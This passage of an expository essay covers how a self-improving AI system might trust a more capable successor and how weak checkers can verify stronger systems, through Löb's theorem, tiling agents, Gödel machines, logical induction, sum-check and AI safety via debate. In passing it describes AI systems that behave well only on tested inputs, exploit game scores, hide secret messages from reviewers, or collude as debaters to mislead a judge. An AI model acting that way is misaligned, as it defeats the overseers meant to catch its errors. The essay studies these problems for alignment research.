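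This is a small interpreter with a policy that is easy to state. A successor that makes better predictions has to change some of the old answers, so it would fail this policy. Someone would have to write a more permissive policy that still excludes harmful changes. Amin's design also lets the system modify a gate, but only with the approval of another gate one level up. Löb's theorem is a further obstacle if the system is to replace its checker with one that can prove more.

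Such a gate rejects good modifications that nobody can prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita points this out about proof-carrying code in general, and the objection applies fully to a successor designed to be checked. This drawback may be serious for AI systems, because developers train neural networks instead of assembling them from verified parts. A strict gate will reject a trained network with no useful proof about its behaviour, even if that network is the best available successor.

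### Supervisors that need supervision

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI system supervise the first only moves the problem to the supervisor. A supervisor weaker than the first system sees only part of that system's behaviour, and the system can misbehave in the part it doesn't see. To avoid this, the supervisor must itself be a general, self-modifying AI system, which then needs its own supervisor, and so on without end.

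The first half of the argument is sound for supervisors that only observe behaviour. For any test schedule that a program can compute in advance, there is a system that behaves well on exactly the inputs tested and badly on all the others. Gumbau Mezquita extends this to every evaluator that finishes its work, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many inputs. But an evaluator that reads code can reason about infinitely many inputs at once. For example, it can conclude from the instruction "multiply the input by two" that every whole-number input gives an even output.

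The second half fails for the same reason. A proof checker can verify claims about programs far more capable than itself, and it doesn't have to be intelligent or modify itself. The chain of supervisors can therefore end with a short fixed program. People still have to trust that program, as Gumbau Mezquita says of whatever is at the top of the chain. But they can read it, and different groups can write their own versions and compare the results. For the proof of the fifth busy beaver value, Coq experts also looked for signs that the proof exploited a bug in the checker.

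### When the proof is about the wrong thing

A correct proof shows only that a program satisfies its specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification does not also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Some specifications are short enough to check by eye. A reader who trusts Coq can accept the fifth busy beaver value after reading only the 121-line file that defines Turing machines and states the theorem, and can skip the proof, which is tens of thousands of lines long. The seL4 specification, by contrast, is about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code, and even a correct proof could leave a mistake in it undetected.

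A proof also depends on its model of the world. The seL4 proof assumed that the hardware works as described, and the kernel's formal model left out the guesses processors make about which instructions will come next. In 2018 researchers announced the Spectre attacks, which exploit those guesses to steal secrets.

For AI systems, Melo and colleagues consider the judge function the main practical difficulty. They give the example of an agent that earns reward for its score in a game and finds a way to collect points without finishing it. A correct proof that the agent maximizes its score would not give the designers what they wanted. A more capable successor would probably be better at finding such loopholes. Many of the tasks people would most like to give it, such as advising a government honestly, have no specification that a proof could show it meets.

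## Can a reasoner trust a successor that can prove more than it can?

The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its next move against Garry Kasparov. If they could have worked out its moves in their heads, they could have beaten him themselves. They still had good grounds to expect it to play to win, because they knew how it searched through lines of play. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the title term to mean reasoning about a system whose exact future actions the reasoner can't predict.

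Fallenstein and Soares (2015) argue in *Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents* that a self-improving system that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. This holds only when time is limited, since with unlimited time the system could run the successor's code. Otherwise, it must rely on general facts, such as that the successor will prove an action safe before taking it.

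Fallenstein and Soares say that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximizes expected utility, doesn't capture this kind of reasoning. They review work on agents that use formal proofs instead. They doubt that real systems would act entirely on proofs, but consider such agents the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T but runs a million times faster. The agent can't approve this successor on general grounds, even though it sounds like the safest one possible.

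Write □φ for "T proves φ". The agent knows that its successor will take an action b only if □(b is safe). To conclude that b really is safe, it needs to prove in T that

□(b is safe) → b is safe

and it needs this for every action b that the successor might take. Löb's theorem, from 1955, says that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. So T proves the line above only for actions that it can also prove safe directly. If T proved it for every action, T would also prove that it is safe to set fire to the laboratory.

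The theorem applies to any formal system that can express basic arithmetic. Its proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Gödel showed how to construct sentences that refer to themselves in this way. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T can reason as follows:

1. If T proves ψ, then T also proves □ψ, because it can check the proof.
2. From ψ and □ψ together, φ follows. So if T proves ψ, it proves φ.
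3. By assumption, if T proves φ, then φ is true. So if T proves ψ, then φ is true. But this is just what ψ states, so T has now proved ψ.
4. Since T has proved ψ, it can also prove □ψ. With step 3, it proves φ.

Gödel's result about consistency is the special case in which φ is a contradiction.

Little of this depends on arithmetic. An agent has the same problem if it can form such sentences, knows whatever follows from its knowledge, and knows what it knows. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agency in game theory and computer science use, become inconsistent for this reason. It proposes weaker logics that avoid the problem. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with limited memory and time.

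The theorem rules out only approval in advance. If the successor hands over its proof that b is safe, the builder can check it, and by doing so proves the same thing itself, as in proof-carrying modification. But the builder then has to check a proof for every decision, which may be impossible if the successor acts in microseconds or on another planet.

### A successor with a weaker system

The simplest fix is to give the successor a weaker formal system. Set theory proves that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true, so an agent that uses set theory can approve a successor that uses Peano arithmetic. That successor must then give its own successor an even weaker system.

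The drop in proof strength from an agent to its successor can be much smaller. Suppose T₀ is a formal system whose theorems are true, and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus the assumption that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. The hundredth successor uses T₀, and the sequence has to stop there.

In practice this may matter less than it seems. Describing Tₙ takes little more than T₀ and the number n, so a designer could start with n = 10^100, and no line of machines would ever use up that many generations. A faster successor can also prove far more than its builder in any given year, even though the builder could eventually prove everything the successor can. But the builder still can't approve a successor whose axioms are at least as strong as its own.

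Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, looked for agents that approve near copies of themselves without this countdown. They called these "tiling agents" because the same pattern repeats, like tiles on a floor. They found two constructions that allow an endless line of successors while keeping every agent's formal system at or above a fixed strength.

Marcello's waterfall uses an endless series of formal systems, in which an agent using any one system can trust a successor that uses the next. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* explains how this leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is that someone eventually presses a button. The agent trusts its successor to achieve the goal, so it proves that the goal will be achieved even if it doesn't press the button today. The successor reasons the same way the next day, and nobody ever presses the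 button. Every agent in the line has proved something false, although none of the proofs contradict each other. A modified version, the consistency waterfall, avoids the paradox.

The other construction is called parametric polymorphism. In Fallenstein's version, the formal system has a symbol κ for a whole number that the axioms don't specify. If κ is above zero, the agent may trust the system's theorems, but only with κ − 1 in place of κ. Suppose the goal is to stay safe for the next κ steps. A successor that takes over after one step will prove that its actions are safe for κ steps. The agent can trust this only for κ − 1 steps, but its own step brings the total to κ. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the statement the agent trusts is slightly weaker than the one the successor proves.

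The same device prevents procrastination. If someone has to press the button within κ days, the agent can leave it to the successor only if it can prove that κ is above zero. It can't prove this, so it presses the button now.

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) calls the two constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor". He suggests letting the new agent think but not act, perhaps by restricting which parts of its own code the machine may rewrite.

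*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* lists further difficulties. An agent may prove a hard theorem, record it in a notebook and find the note a week later. It can infer that it once proved the theorem, but for the usual reason it can't infer that the theorem is true. Weaver proposed that an agent should be willing to act on "I proved φ" as if it were φ, which solves the notebook problem but not the original one. An agent with a strict safety rule may also want to destroy itself, because it can't prove that it will still be safe tomorrow. The waterfall agents avoid this only by rewriting themselves at every step. Agents that use κ can keep running unchanged, but they trust an exact copy only about later decisions, so they can't simply follow a copy that has already worked out what to do in the present situation.

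### The Gödel machine

Ten years before the work on tiling, Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a search for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function u that scores how well things go. The search is a version of Levin's, applied to programs that write proofs. It continues until it finds a new program together with a proof that

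u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep running the current program)

The machine then switches to the new program. This program may replace any of the software, including the proof search, the axioms and the utility function, as long as the change scores higher on the old utility function.

Schmidhuber proves that such a switch is "globally optimal", meaning that switching now is better than waiting, though the new program may not be the best possible. The current program would go on searching, so the value of keeping it includes every rewrite it might find later. A rewrite that helps a little today but rules out a much better one next week would therefore fail the comparison. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful.

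Such proofs needn't settle every detail. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8.30. It doesn't have time to find the best route, but it can prove that leaving now is better than staying hungry. It can then plan the route on the way.

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true for a switch to be good in reality. A robot whose axioms leave out a cliff might consistently prove that it should drive forwards.

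Later rewrites raise a harder problem. Schmidhuber correctly answers the worry that they could be destructive by saying that the first proof must already cover them, because they affect the value of switching. But Löb's theorem makes such proofs hard to find. For instance, Schmidhuber suggests that the machine might easily prove that it is worth doubling the speed of part of its proof search. But a faster search is worthwhile only if the rewrites it finds are good. The machine can't establish this by arguing that it will have proved them good from its axioms, since that would require it to trust its own theorems in general. It would need some other argument about those particular rewrites.

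More recent programs named after the Gödel machine replace the proofs with tests. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes one that also evolves the scoring agents, so that they can keep up with the systems they judge.

### Alexander's theorem on endorsement

Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion by ranking agents with ordinals, which extend the whole numbers past infinity. After all the whole numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω × 2 and ω².

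Alexander writes ordinals as programs. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. A program that prints only programs of this kind stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals those programs stand for. For example, a program that prints only the program for 0 stands for 1, and a program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω. To go higher, one has to notice a pattern and go beyond it, and Alexander conjectures that this takes more intelligence each time.

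His agents are highly idealized. They sit in an empty room for all eternity and list everything they know, all of it true. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal above every ordinal for which it knows a program. Agent A "totally endorses" agent B if it meets two conditions:

- A knows that everything B knows is true.
- For any property that a formula can express, A knows a program that lists exactly the numbers B knows to have that property.

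Informally, the second condition is that A knows B's code. Alexander proves that if A totally endorses B, then A is strictly more intelligent than B. Since A knows B's code, it has a program that lists every program B knows to stand for an ordinal. Since A also knows that B is truthful, it knows that every listed program does stand for an ordinal. So A knows that the listing program itself stands for an ordinal, and that ordinal is larger than every ordinal B knows.

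Any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, so there is no endless chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next. William Reinhardt showed in 1985 that an agent can't totally endorse itself either.

Alexander takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. A machine that designs another presumably knows the new machine's code, and it will want the new machine not to believe mathematical falsehoods. If the designer knows that it has succeeded, it totally endorses the new machine and is therefore the more intelligent of the two. The new machine will later learn from the world, but at any moment it has made only finitely many observations, and someone could tell them all to the designer. Alexander allows one possible exception, in which two machines each write half of a third and keep their halves secret from each other. He says the argument makes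 an explosion less certain but doesn't entirely rule it out.

The weak step in the argument is the move from wanting the new machine to be truthful to knowing that it is. Alexander's own theorem leads to a counterexample. Suppose A writes a successor B that knows everything A knows, plus A's code and the assumption that whatever A knows is true. A can do this with a copy of its own code and a few extra lines. Since A is truthful, so is B. B also totally endorses A, so by the theorem B is more intelligent than A. B can build a more intelligent successor in the same way, and this can continue indefinitely.

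Each machine in this line endorses its predecessor but not its successor. A knows B's code but can't know that B is truthful, because that would mean knowing that A is truthful. So building B is a gamble on A's axioms, similar to the one mathematicians take whenever they assume that set theory is consistent. If A's axioms contained a subtle mistake, B would inherit it and might draw worse conclusions from it.

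Even when a builder totally endorses its successor, the ranking gives little information about what the successor can do in practice. Alexander's agents have unlimited time, so a machine and a copy that runs a thousand times faster get the same ordinal. A successor with a slightly lower ordinal but much faster hardware could outperform its builder at nearly everything.

### Trust in probabilities

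Löb's theorem concerns proof, but people mostly trust each other on weaker grounds. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents a theory of reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) summarizes the theory.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a price. A share in a statement φ pays a dollar if φ is true, so a reasoner that considers φ 70 percent likely will buy or sell shares at 70 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader who follows an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. They prove that a program can be a logical inductor for any formal system T, using only a slow process that lists T's theorems.

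Such a reasoner can learn to trust a source that produces theorems faster than it can prove them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan produced results without proofs, and after Hardy had slowly verified enough of them, he had good reason to believe new ones before he could check them. If an efficient program outputs an endless series of theorems, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to each new one approaches 100 percent, even if its proof is far too long to have been found yet. The inductor also learns to expect that T, if consistent, won't produce a contradiction within any stated number of steps, although T can't prove its own consistency.

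A logical inductor can also trust its future self, though the obvious definition of that trust can fail for self-referential sentences. Under that definition, if the reasoner learns it will later be more than 90 percent sure of φ, it should be at least 90 percent sure now. Let φ be the sentence "I will later give this sentence a probability below 90 percent". If the reasoner learns that the later probability will be above 90 percent, it knows that φ is false, so the right probability now is close to zero.

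The problem arises when the reasoner learns exactly which side of 90 percent its later probability falls on. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the sharp threshold with a gradual one, so that a probability just above it counts only partly. They prove that with this change the reasoner trusts its later self, with an error that shrinks to zero over time. On day n, the later self could be the reasoner on day 2^n, after vastly more thought, so a reasoner can coherently trust something that has proved much more than it has.

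This result is stronger than saying that the reasoner expects no change in its opinion on average. A reasoner could be 50 percent sure of φ and expect its later self to learn the truth and then believe the opposite. Its expected later opinion would still be 50 percent, but it wouldn't trust its later self.

The guarantees hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how long this takes are poor, their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, and it doesn't make decisions. The self-trust theorem is about the same reasoner at a later time. For an outside successor, the closest result is the one about Ramanujan, which assumes that every claim in the series is a theorem, so it offers no protection against a successor that earns trust with a million true claims and then makes a false one.

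### Tiling without proofs

Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this to prove new tiling theorems about agents that maximize expected utility. One agent trusts another, in their sense, if it wouldn't modify the other given the chance. A property tiles if an agent that has it trusts its own later choices.

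The agents follow updateless decision theory, under which they do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. One version chooses a response to every possible situation in a single calculation. As long as its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, it never has a reason to modify itself, because it could have planned the same behaviour without the modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent has already settled all its later choices, so it never has to trust a decision it can't foresee.

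In another version, the agent makes one choice at a time, which is more realistic but can leave its choices poorly coordinated. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button twice and loses its memory in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, red is the better choice now, so it misses the $10 and would then have reason to modify itself.

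Demski and colleagues prove that the agent has no reason to modify itself if it expects no such failures of coordination and each modification changes only one later response. The agent needs to know only that its usual decision rule will produce the later choice, not what that choice will be.

But it also has to estimate the value of that choice at least as highly as if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they admit that this requirement nearly violates the principle behind Vingean reflection. Deep Blue's programmers, by contrast, expected good moves but couldn't say how good they would be.

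Demski and colleagues hope to replace the assumption with something like logical induction, in which an agent can be uncertain about the results of its own calculations. But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that acted on what it would have committed to at the start could behave very badly. They conjecture that some extra conditions might solve this, but expect even the improved theorems to be "woefully unrealistic". Their existing theorems cover an agent that keeps its decision rule. *Embedded Agency* describes handing over to a more intelligent successor with a better rule as a harder version of the tiling problem.

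## How can a weak checker get reliable answers from a stronger system?

A system that can't trust its successor in general can still ask it questions and check the answers one at a time. This is worthwhile if checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, has precise results about when checking is easier. The stronger party is called the prover, which supplies answers and may lie, and the weaker party is called the verifier, which checks them.

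### Certificates

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines that someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if a stronger system supplies 300 names, checking them takes only 44,850 lookups, one for each pair.

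The list of names is a certificate. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the question's length. The class P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, because the checking program can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. P versus NP is the question of whether NP contains any others, and it was still open in early December 2026.

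In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put the chance that P and NP differ at 96 percent. He had lowered his estimate from 97 to 95 percent after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that one standard problem in NP takes exponentially long to solve. He raised it slightly when both companies proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Some problems whose answers are quick to check are therefore easier to solve than many researchers had assumed, but no known method solves all of them quickly.

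A counterexample to a mathematical conjecture is also a certificate. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that send each point of a space to another point by polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches a tiny region around each point. According to the conjecture, if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, then polynomial formulas can also reverse the map, so it never sends two points to the same place. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a map of three-dimensional space, found with the AI model Claude Fable, that disproves this. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

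(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls the counterexample extremely quick to verify. It is a map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but which sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check the three points with pen and paper. Finding the map was much harder, because about 1,300 coefficients had to cancel out for the determinant to be constant, and a polynomial of this kind has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the map.

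*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the counterexample with the proof assistant Isabelle, and checks in Lean appeared on the day of the announcement. These checks did not require trusting Claude Fable or knowing how it had found the map.

### Freivalds' test

Some answers are easy to check without a certificate. Suppose a stronger system multiplies two matrices A and B, which are square tables of numbers with 10,000 rows and columns, and returns a matrix C. The ordinary method takes 10,000³, or 10^12, products of single numbers. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check C:

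1. Pick a random list r of 10,000 zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and reject C if this list differs from the one in step 2.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes 10^8 products, so one round takes 3 × 10^8. If C is correct, the two lists always agree. If C has a wrong entry in column j, that error affects the list in step 3 only when the jth number in r is 1. Whatever the other numbers in r are, at least one of the two possible values of the jth number makes the lists differ. Each round therefore catches a wrong answer with probability at least one half. Twenty rounds take 6 × 10^9 products and miss an error with probability at most 1/2^20, less than one in a million.

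This guarantee doesn't depend on where C came from, because the verifier picks r after receiving C, so the prover can't prepare for it. A test on typical cases, by contrast, can fail when an optimizer has searched for its weaknesses.

Matrices can be multiplied faster than by the ordinary method, at least in theory. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports an OpenAI result that n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in about n^2.25 steps, ignoring constant factors. For large enough matrices the test is still faster, because it takes only about n² steps, about as many as reading the matrices takes.

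### Claims that nothing goes wrong

A prover can show that a design can fail by supplying just one input that makes it fail. The claim that no input makes it fail covers every possible input, and an alarm circuit with 300 on-off sensors has 2^300 of them, or about 2 × 10^90.

Deciding whether a circuit is safe on every input is coNP-complete, even for simple circuits. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has a quickly checkable certificate, and a coNP-complete question is at least as hard as any other in the class. If every safe circuit had a short, quickly checkable certificate of its safety, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt. Many circuits do have short safety proofs, especially if someone designed them with a proof in mind. Every safe circuit also has some certificate, such as a table of what it does on every input, but that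 certificate may be far too long to read. By contrast, no certificate of any length is enough for a small evaluator to certify that a long program is the shortest possible.

A verifier can do better if it can ask the prover randomly chosen questions. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced around 1990, lets a prover show how many inputs make a circuit fail, even if the number is zero.

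First, the verifier turns the circuit into a polynomial g that equals 1 on every input that makes the circuit fail and 0 on every other input. It does this by replacing "not a" with 1 − a, "a and b" with ab, and "a or b" with a + b − ab. (Large circuits need an extra variable for each gate to keep the polynomial manageable.) Adding up g over all inputs then gives the number of failures. Both sides calculate modulo a large prime p, which means they keep only the remainder after dividing by p. The protocol continues as follows:

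1. The prover states the total, which is 0 if the circuit never fails.
2. The prover sends a polynomial s(t) in one variable. This should be the total of g when the first input is t and the others run through all combinations of 0 and 1.
3. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the stated total. It then picks a random number r₁ from 0 to p − 1 and sets the first input to r₁. The prover is now committed to a new total, s(r₁), for the remaining inputs.
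4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other inputs.
5. When every input has a random value, the verifier calculates g(r₁, …, rₙ) itself and accepts only if the result equals the last total.

For example, a circuit with three inputs and g = xy(1 − z) fails only when x and y are 1 and z is 0. Suppose p is 101 and the prover claims that the circuit never fails. The correct first polynomial is s(t) = t, but s(0) + s(1) would then be 1 instead of the claimed 0. So the prover sends a false polynomial, say s(t) = 0. The two polynomials agree only at t = 0, so unless the verifier picks 0, the prover has to defend another false total. Suppose the verifier picks 57, 20 and 5, and the prover keeps sending 0. At the end the verifier calculates 57 × 20 × (1 − 5) = −4,560, which is 86 modulo 101 instead of 0, and rejects the claim.

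The verifier accepts a false claim only if one of its random numbers is a point where a false polynomial and the correct one agree. In this example the chance is at most 3 in 101, and a larger prime makes it negligible. With 300 sensors, the verifier has to evaluate g at one point instead of 2^300 points.

Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A polynomial-time verifier can check a claimed answer to any PSPACE problem by questioning a single prover it doesn't trust.

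The theorem puts no limit on the prover's computing time. For an arbitrary circuit with 300 sensors, the honest prover may have to add up 2^300 terms, which no physical computer could do. If a real machine can carry out the calculation, newer protocols keep the prover's work manageable and the verifier's far smaller. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that cryptographic versions are already in wide use. These protect the verifier only against provers with limited computing time.

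### Questions that depend on human judgement

Certificates and interactive proofs need an exact statement to prove, and many goals don't have one. If a client asks an AI system for a fair contract, the only available standard may be what a good lawyer would say about each clause. Complexity theorists represent the lawyer as an oracle, a box that answers questions without revealing how it works.

Sum-check doesn't work with such a box because the verifier finishes by evaluating the polynomial at values like 57, 20 and 5, although the real inputs are only ever 0 or 1. If 1 means that a clause is present and 0 means that it is absent, a lawyer can judge a clause that is present, but 57 doesn't correspond to anything a lawyer could judge.

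Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol with a single prover works efficiently for every calculation that uses an oracle. If the verdict on a contract depends on every one of a million judgements being right, the verifier has to check them all. But suppose changing up to 1 percent of the lawyer's answers would never change the verdict. To get a false verdict accepted, the prover must misreport more than 1 percent of the answers, and a random check of a few hundred will probably expose this. Chen and colleagues build protocols on this idea, with extra steps to make sure the prover asked the right questions. They argue that the assumption is reasonable for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a verdict that one mistake could overturn is of little use.

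### Debate between two provers

Another solution is to add a second prover that argues the opposite side. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They proved that a polynomial-time judge can settle any PSPACE question by listening to a debate between two debaters with unlimited computing power. Unlike the single-prover result, this result still holds when the computation uses an oracle.

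Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of one AI system that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function gives the wrong result on a certain input. The writer defends the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. A person can check the version in a minute without understanding the program.

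The judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a debate about the output of a circuit. Alice writes down the value of every gate. If her final answer is wrong, at least one gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob points to it. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three bits of what Alice wrote, which for a circuit of about a billion gates is 33 bits in total. The researchers also prove that for any question a debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. But they again assume that the debaters are all-powerful, so Bob can always find the mistake.

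### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing time, so Bob may know that Alice is wrong without being able to find her mistake. Suppose Alice multiplies two enormous primes and claims that the product is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, so he has to guess which range to dispute. Alice then divides that range into ten more, and he has to guess again. After a few rounds he has almost certainly disputed a true claim, and he loses. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it had emerged in experiments.

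In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Both debaters can then be efficient, but they can't save work by expanding only the disputed parts of the argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) instead have Bob estimate how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They continue with that sub-claim, and a person judges the last one. If Alice named the right direction, her reward depends on the size of Bob's error. In the example of the ten ranges, Bob can give each a 90 percent chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know which range is the exception, so she will probably pick one where he is off by only 10 points. If she uses the same trick again, he will be off by about 1 point, so she gains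 almost nothing from a flaw that neither of them can find.

An honest Alice needs a stable argument whose sub-claims she can answer correctly. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims can't greatly change its conclusion. If all her arguments are unstable, she loses even when she is right, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting true claims. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. In the proof, Bob's work grows about eightfold with each extra sub-claim per round. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026.

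*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with a simpler protocol. Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a question agree with her, and that 66 of them do. If most don't, at most 49 do, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because checking one of the 66 at random gives him at least a one in four chance of finding a false report. If Alice says instead that exactly 50 papers agree with her, a single false report could change the result, and Bob would have little chance of finding it. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error, and she then loses.

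If Bob's chance of picking a false sub-claim is at least 1/ρ at each of d levels, one debate exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates are enough to catch Alice with 99 percent probability. Each debate ends with one question to a person, whereas checking everything would take 99^5 questions, or about 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and that this holds for every question, not only on average. They also prove that no protocol can do much better than ρ^d questions if it treats human judgement as an oracle.

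Alice's argument about the ten ranges fails this test, because one false sub-claim is enough to overturn it. Under any limit on sensitivity strict enough to save work, she would lose with this argument even if her number were prime, and would have to find one that depends less on any single sub-claim.

All these forms of debate assume that the person's answers at the end are correct and that an able opponent will try to expose Alice's mistakes. Chen and colleagues doubt the second assumption. If both debaters are copies of the same successor, they may share a blind spot or a reason to mislead the judge, and then neither will point out the false step.

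### Is checking usually easier than finding?

These protocols are useful only if the answers people want can be checked. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people commonly believe checking is easier than finding because they think about NP, which contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. His counterexample is the halting problem, since anyone can write a program that halts, but no program can check whether an arbitrary program halts.

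Christiano replies that most people base the belief that checking work is easier than producing it on everyday experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often uncover a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. In the halting example, he would write a program that obviously halts, and he would send back anyone else's program if he couldn't follow it.

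Christiano's answer works whenever the builder can supply a certificate. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes can give both primes to a verifier who couldn't find them from the product alone. For a yes-or-no question, checking never has to be harder than solving, because a verifier with as much computing time as the solver can solve the problem itself. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of the popular belief for programs in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, showing that finding correct statements about what a program does is harder than checking supplied ones.

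Wentworth's stronger point is about adversaries. He says that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to do it if missing an error meant a death sentence. Christiano answers that under such a rule nobody would be competent to write papers either. Wentworth also thinks it is easier to write secure software than to verify that a given piece of software is secure. Christiano agrees that verification can be hard, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But he argues that a reported flaw is usually easy to confirm, so people can have other AI systems look for flaws and then check their reports. He asked for examples of flaws that are hard to recognize even after someone has pointed them out. He had looked at entries to a contest for C programs with hidden malicious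 behaviour, and found that laypeople could understand the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

Wentworth responds that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. He suggests that the unreliability of juries is a sign that such examples exist. Christiano thinks researchers can still look for milder cases, such as flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and that in software they can settle a dispute by carrying out the attack.

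The obfuscated arguments problem challenges Christiano's position without relying on the kind of example he asked for. Alice's claim about one range is false, and this would be easy to confirm if anyone named a factor in that range, but no critic can find one. Fixing every reported flaw also doesn't show that none are left. Suppose a plan must not contain a secret message to other AI systems. A critic who finds such a message can prove it is there, but even an honest author may be unable to prove there isn't one. Christiano's view is therefore strongest for work that a builder can make easy to check and for uses that can tolerate a few missed flaws, while Wentworth's is strongest when one missed flaw would be a disaster and the builder may have hidden it.

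### Knowing what the other system knows

Christiano has also tried to define what an overseer needs to be safe from hidden flaws, a condition he calls universality. Roughly, the overseer must know everything the system it oversees knows, including anything the system could use to deceive it.

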